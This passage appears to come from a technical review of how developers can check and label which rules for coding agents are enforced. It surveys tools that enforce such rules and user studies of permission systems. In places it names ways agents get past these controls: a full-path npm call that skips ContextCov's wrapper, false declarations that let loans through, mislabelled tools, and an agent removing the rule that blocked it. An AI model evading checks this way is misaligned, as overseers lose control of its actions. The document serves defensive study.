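If the developer searches three months of records and finds no denied `npm publish`, the agent may never have tried to publish. The deny rule may also be misspelled or in the wrong file, in which case any attempts would have gone ahead without a logged denial. If the records include commands, the developer can also look for accepted calls. One accepted `npm publish` shows that the rule did not stop it. If there are no accepted calls either, the records show no attempt to publish, and only a test can show whether the rule works.

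A useful record therefore includes attempts as well as denials. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi counted both in 74 Claude Code transcripts from his own laptop, covering 20 September to 14 October 2026.

| Action | Attempts | Blocked by the hook |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive deletion (removing a folder and everything in it) | 19 | 13 |
| Force-push | 4 | 4 |

The 17 blocks show that the hook was running and could stop both kinds of command. But he doesn't explain why it didn't block six deletions. The hook may have allowed some folders by design, or its pattern may have missed those commands. Anyone who looked only at the 13 denials would not have known that these deletions went through.

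The perfect score on force-pushes is also weak evidence, because it covers only four attempts and future commands may differ from those four. The same hook's pattern for another destructive Git command missed some forms of that command, and you cannot find this kind of fault by counting successful blocks.

### Keeping a written list accurate

After these checks, the developer could add a list to the project that marks the publishing rule as enforced and the one about customer secrets as advisory. This would help the newcomer, but the list can become wrong without anyone editing it. A colleague might delete the deny rule, or an update might change what it covers.

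Hassanzadeh Aliabadi measured how well a language model finds such outdated statements. Each month, an agent with read-only access compared his repository's documentation with its files and history. To test this audit, he ran it three times with each of three models on a snapshot containing 47 statements he knew were out of date.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, but it found only 49.6% of the 47 outdated statements per run on average, and 30 across its three runs combined. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41.1% per run and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 26.2%. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements. In every run, at least 93% of the reported problems were correct. A team can therefore take a reported error seriously, but a clean report doesn't prove that its list is accurate.

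The true detection rate may be lower. An earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47 statements, so the test favoured errors that models can find. The audits also found nine outdated statements that he hadn't known about, so his list of errors was incomplete.

He also planted 20 errors, and how often the audits found them depended heavily on the type of error. The audits caught wrong schedules for automatic jobs in all 27 chances, because another file directly contradicted the schedules. They caught wrong descriptions of what a script does in only 6 of 18. An entry such as "a hook blocks edits to `.env`" describes what a script does, so an error in a list of enforced rules could be among the hardest for an audit to notice. However, the 18 chances came from just two planted errors in one person's repository, so the rate could be quite different for other projects.

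He recommends automatic checks for any fact that code can verify, and in his replayed tasks such a check stopped outdated counts from entering the documentation. A similar script could confirm before each commit that every rule marked "enforced" still has its deny rule or hook in the settings file. That would catch a deleted rule, but not a deny rule that matches the wrong folder or a hook that crashes whenever it runs. The developer would still have to repeat the harmless tests to find those.

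## Which designs would make the boundary visible and auditable?

A developer who tests every rule by hand must repeat the tests after each update or change of settings. Software could do much of this work by showing whether anything enforces each rule. Four designs could help: labels on written rules, automatic translation of sentences into checks, messages and logs that name the rule, and permissions stated as consequences, such as spending or deleting.

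### A label beside each rule

When the developer types "never run npm publish" into CLAUDE.md, the editor could search the settings for a matching deny rule and show "enforced" or "advisory" next to the line. This would provide the feedback that Yan found missing from instruction files.

The software would first need to determine whether a control could apply the rule. Koch, whose work Yan cites, proposes a process for deciding whether a governance rule can be observed and whether it can be enforced. A check may detect a violation without being able to enforce the rule. For example, a scan of yesterday's server log may reveal a customer's password, but too late to prevent the leak.

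Yan labels each rule that has no matching control with one of three reasons: the platform lacks the necessary information, added code could check the rule, or the rule needs open-ended judgement. Giving the reason would help developers more than the word "advisory" alone, because they could then tell whether a hook is worth writing.

A fuller label could describe each control's limits. In this made-up project, the team has labelled four lines of its instruction file.

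| Line in the file | Control | What the control covers | What stays with the model | When it last acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never run npm publish" | Deny rule in `.claude/settings.json` | The usual forms of the command | Whether to try another way of publishing | Denied a call on 3 November |
| "Commit and push only when asked" | Ask rules on `git commit` and `git push` | Matching commands wait for a person's answer | When to propose a commit or push | Prompted on 9 November, and the user approved |
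| "Never commit secrets or tokens" | Scanner that the team added | Text in the format of known credentials | Recognising any other secret | Ran on 9 November, but has never blocked a commit |
| "Never put customer secrets in logs" | None | Nothing | The whole rule | Never |

This table shows a newcomer that the lines about publishing and customer secrets have very different protection, although both use the word "never". Software could fill in the second column from the settings and the last from the logs. The middle columns are harder to fill in because that requires knowing what each control misses.

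A record with no blocks doesn't show that the scanner's patterns work, so a label could also give the date the scanner last blocked a fake token in a test.

The main objection to labels is that they can give false assurance. If an automatic labeller over-reported matches as Yan's language model did, about two-thirds of its "enforced" labels would be wrong. A labeller should therefore mark uncertain cases as advisory, and check that the control is switched on before labelling a rule enforced.

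An unlabelled file can also mislead people, and a label that states its gaps at least gives them a chance to notice those gaps. But people may read "enforced" and skip the rest. In the private browsing experiment, browsers' explanations did not correct most misconceptions. None of the studies discussed here showed developers labels like these, so it is unclear how much such labels would help.

Where the label is stored also matters. A label typed into CLAUDE.md can become outdated, and the model will read it too. A note that nothing enforces a rule might make the model less likely to follow that rule. A text editor could avoid both problems by generating the label from the current settings and showing it on screen without saving it to the file.

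### Turning sentences into checks

A label describes controls that already exist. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a system that creates new ones from an instruction file in five steps:

1. A parser splits the file into separate rules and records the headings above each one. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes "For backend testing, use the pytest framework for all unit and integration tests."
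2. The model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, patterns in source code, code structure that a program can check, and design principles that need judgement.
3. Claude Code writes a Python check for each rule in the first three groups and tries it on samples. For design principles, it writes instructions for a model that will act as a judge.
4. ContextCov saves each check with the original sentence, the rewritten version and the headings. Developers can read, edit or disable it.
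5. ContextCov runs the checks on the agent's commands and code.

ContextCov checks commands by putting small scripts in front of programs such as npm. When the agent runs `npm`, the shell finds ContextCov's script first, and the real program starts only if the command passes. In Sharma's example, based on the instruction file of Microsoft's code editor VS Code, ContextCov blocks `npm run compile`, quotes the rule "NEVER use npm run compile" and tells the agent to check the build task's output instead.

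Only the command checks stop an action before it happens. The checks on source code and structure report violations to the agent so it can correct them, and the judge of design principles only gives warnings. An agent can still bypass the script that checks npm commands by starting npm with its full file path. Sharma designed ContextCov for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes, not as a security sandbox.

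Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The tasks were older than today's instruction files, so a language model wrote an AGENTS.md for each project from its contributor guides, code-checking settings and automated workflows. ContextCov produced 788 checks from these files. The OpenCode agent, running GPT-5.2, attempted every task under three conditions: with AGENTS.md alone, with AGENTS.md and up to five rounds of feedback from a model acting as critic, and with AGENTS.md and up to five rounds of feedback from ContextCov.

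| | AGENTS.md alone | With the model critic | With ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished changes without a violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average violations per change | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

Compliance rose from 67.0% to 88.3% with ContextCov, but it was measured using the same checks that had given the agent feedback. The model critic found no fault in 30.1% of the finished changes made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with AGENTS.md alone. The experiment is good evidence that precise feedback helps an agent pass a particular check, but weaker evidence that the agent did more of what a project's maintainers wanted.

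The 50.3% figure is also doubtful. Sharma reports 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations for the critic arrangement under both ContextCov's checks and the critic's own judgement. These two methods are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set of figures may be a mistake. This doesn't affect the comparison between 67.0% and 88.3%.

With ContextCov, all the remaining violations concerned patterns in source code. None concerned commands or code structure.

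### Who checks the translation?

A faulty translation of an instruction can enforce the wrong rule every time. Even ContextCov's pytest example adds "all unit and integration tests" to the original "Use pytest".

To measure such errors, Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, where they reported 5,435 violations. Human reviewers examined 384 of these and agreed with 82.8%, so about one in six was a false alarm. The sample included only places the checks had flagged, so it can't show how many real violations they missed.

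ContextCov lets developers inspect the generated code but doesn't require it. Other systems divide this work differently. Several of them are for ordinary software and write access policies, which state who may do what with which data. They have the same problem of checking what a sentence means.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) relies mainly on automatic tests to check its policies. It takes a sentence such as "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions" and extracts the decision, the people, the action and the resource, along with any condition or purpose. It then uses these parts to write both the policy and its tests. If it misreads "nurses" as all hospital staff, the policy and the tests will contain the same mistake, so the policy will pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this risk and plan to generate the tests separately. People can also inspect and edit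 the result of each step.

The system accepted 389 statements and produced working code for 371. Of the resulting policies, 82.2% passed the tests for requests they should allow, and 98.9% passed the tests for requests they should refuse. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the policies refuse anything they don't explicitly allow, and a policy that refused everything would have passed every refusal test.

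*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) adds a review before the system writes any policy. The system breaks the requirements into small pieces, each linked to its source sentence, and a reviewer, either a person or a language model, approves or rejects each piece. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album under rules that include "The producer may also download any track". This could mean that the producer may download without being in the band, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download. The reviewer has to decide which meaning is right.

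From the approved pieces, AutoCedar calculates two limits for each kind of request. Let L be the requests that the policy must allow, U the requests that it may allow at most, and P the requests that it actually allows. A verifier then proves that:

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

If the policy falls outside these limits, the model receives an example of a request that the policy wrongly allows or refuses, and tries again. The lower limit catches policies that are too strict. For the publishing rule, U would exclude every request to publish, while L could include running the tests, so a policy that blocked all of npm would fail.

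Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 requirements for which they already had a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar finished 197 policies, and 19 of them were wrong. The requirements may also have been clearer than rules people write in a hurry, because a language model wrote them from precise specifications.

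The proof depends on the review being correct. If a reviewer approves "band member" as a general role instead of membership of this album's band, members of any band could download the album, and no later check would detect the error.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) starts from an agent's system prompt, tool definitions and policy documents, which are closer to an instruction file. One part of the system generates policies in Cedar, the policy language AutoCedar also uses. A critic stage then evaluates whether those policies reflect the original instructions.

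Users can also avoid translation by writing the formal rule themselves. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent starts a payment above a set amount, the software asks the user to confirm it. Users have to check that the rule matches what they meant, which requires learning the rule language. Michael and Roesner point out that AgentSpec users can even write their own code as a policy.

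Progent, another system in their review, generates symbolic rules about tools and their inputs, according to Yan. Michael and Roesner report that Progent users can choose one of three responses to a violation. This lets users control what happens when an agent breaks a rule, but it doesn't confirm that the rule prohibits what they intended. Someone who meant to protect customer records could choose the strictest response for a rule that covers the wrong folder.

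### Messages and logs that name the rule

When Claude Code denies a call, its permission record may list only `config` as the source, which doesn't identify the rule. A better message would include the rule's text, the file it came from, and whether fixed code, a model or a person made the decision. The log would record the same details, plus the software version and permission mode.

ContextCov's block messages already quote the original sentence, so the developer can find it in the instruction file. When *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, denies access, its dashboard shows which permission is missing. This helps a user who made the rule too strict, but it also makes it easy to grant more access without considering why the rule existed.

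Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see, and care whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The researchers recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. A log could record both the permission and the request, for example that a rule allowed the agent to delete files but the user had asked only for a list of them.

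Logs are less useful as evidence if someone can rewrite them later. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that saves the evidence for an action before carrying it out and signs the log. Anyone with the log and a public key can recompute each refusal from the recorded inputs, without access to the running system.

In tests with loan approvals, the model stayed within its limit when the instructions stated it, so the system had nothing to block. When the instructions omitted the limit, the model approved six loans outside its mandate, and the system blocked all six.

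In two further sets of requests, the system refused all 41 that declared an amount above the limit, but it paid seven others because the model's declaration gave a lower amount than the loan request. The system can't check whether a declaration matches its source. A coding agent could cause the same problem by falsely declaring that an edit contains no customer secrets, and the signed log would accurately record that false declaration.

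### Permissions stated as consequences

Most people can judge a consequence such as "delete something" more easily than the name of a tool. Yan built a program that applies rules about such consequences. It sits between the agent and its tools, and a language model labels each tool when the agent discovers it. If several rules apply to a call, the program uses the strictest. If the model's answer is uncertain or unusable, the program asks the user.

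Three people labelled 120 tools by hand, and Yan kept 100 of them for the final test. The model identified the main action correctly for 90.0% of those 100 tools, but its full set of action labels matched the human labels for only 69.0%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on ordinary ones may be higher.

The model labels each tool rather than each call. This works for a tool that only sends email, but a shell tool can publish a package, delete a folder or run harmless tests, and a rule about deletion would treat all these commands alike. The labels also depend on the maker's description of the tool, and a malicious maker could describe a tool that deletes records as one that tidies them. Yan did not test such attacks.

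AC4A uses narrower permissions. For example, a user can write that the agent may read their July calendar, and the system turns this sentence into a formal permission for the user to review. But permissions can overlap, so the agent may keep its access after one is removed because another still covers it. A user who sees an entry disappear from the list could wrongly conclude that the agent has lost that access.

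Clearer categories don't guarantee a firmer boundary either. In Yan's experiment, people mostly chose "ask" for such categories and then approved many actions they had never requested.

### The state of the field

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users set an agent's permissions. They looked for three main aims: little effort for the user, a formally defined policy, and deterministic enforcement, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

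| What the proposal offers | Number out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Little effort for the user | 12 |
| Formally defined policy | 11 |
| Deterministic enforcement | 12 |
| Little effort and deterministic enforcement | 5 |
| Little effort and a formal policy | 2 |
| All three | 0 |
| A clear way to change permissions later | 6 |

Three of the 12 proposals with deterministic enforcement rely on asking the user. Their prompts pause the action, but the user's answer can vary, so deterministic enforcement doesn't always let the user predict the outcome.

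Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieves all three aims, but they list one system, FORGE, under each aim. Its users write policies in natural language, the system expresses them formally, and a model takes part in enforcement only if the user's own code calls for one. They may think FORGE meets one aim only partly, but by their own lists it comes closer to achieving all three than the zero in the table suggests.

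The last row matters most to someone who has just discovered a mistake in a rule. Of the six proposals that clearly let users change permissions, two allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals change their policies based on the user's answers to prompts, but the user cannot prevent or undo those changes. The commercial agents in the same study mostly did better on this point. None of the 21 proposals has formally verified enforcement, so a bug in the software that applies a policy could make even a correct policy fail.

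### Which designs have people tried?

The results above for ContextCov, Prose2Policy and AutoCedar come from benchmarks, so they don't show whether people understand which of their rules are binding. Of the other designs, Yan tested consequence-based rules with people, and Hossain and colleagues did the same for more informative prompts and a plain log.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three user studies of traces, the records of an agent's reasoning and actions. They consider it a critical challenge to make traces informative without overwhelming the reader. A log that names every rule for every call could easily be overwhelming.

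Researchers can compare more designs by simulating users. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a test environment separate from the signed log of the same name, compared six ways of involving users in permission decisions, across three scenarios and three kinds of simulated user. User input could significantly improve privacy and security, but realistic behaviour such as fatigue affected the results, and no design was best in every case.

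One design turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Simulations can reveal weak designs before real users depend on them, but they can't show whether a real person would notice that the rule had become too broad.

### When strict checks block useful work

Sharma designed ContextCov to interpret unclear rules strictly. It treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on npm, yarn and bun throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant it for only one folder. This could stop an agent from doing legitimate work in other folders.

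Sharma replies that an unclear rule is a defect, and that a block prompts the developer to fix it by rewriting the rule or adding an exception. The agent can also propose a correction to the instruction file. A person should review these proposals, because otherwise an agent could remove the rule that blocked it.

In the experiment, the agent fixed more bugs under the strict arrangement than with AGENTS.md alone. It fixed 22 that it had failed to fix with AGENTS.md alone, and failed on nine that it had fixed that way. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031), though Sharma didn't correct for comparing three arrangements. Extra rounds of feedback probably don't explain the gain, because the model critic also gave up to five rounds and the agent fixed slightly fewer bugs with it.

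But the rules came from the projects' own documentation and settings, so they probably suited the work. A rule that one developer wrote after a frustrating session might block far more than these did.

Developers can also reduce the burden of strict checks by setting the response to violations separately for each rule. Blocking `npm publish` makes sense because a publication may be impossible to undo. A warning is usually enough for a formatting rule.

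### Rules that should stay advisory

Some rules need judgement that no fixed check can supply. VS Code's instruction file has a rule that one component must not use another's storage keys to make a change. Applying it requires knowing which component owns a key and what the new code is for. ContextCov therefore has a model check this rule and only issues a warning.

Many security rules may be similar. In Yan's study of CLAUDE.md files, a model labelled about a third of the rules (280 of 870) as needing either open-ended judgement or information the platform can't see, though these labels were unreviewed.

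Forcing these rules into fixed checks could be harmful. For example, a ban on the word "customer" in log statements would block harmless messages and still miss a line that records a whole user object.

The developer can still enforce part of such a rule. A scanner could block edits that contain credentials in known formats, while the sentence in CLAUDE.md covers everything else. The label for "never put customer secrets in logs" would list the formats the scanner recognises, mark the rest as advisory, and include a request for a person to review any edit that adds a log statement.
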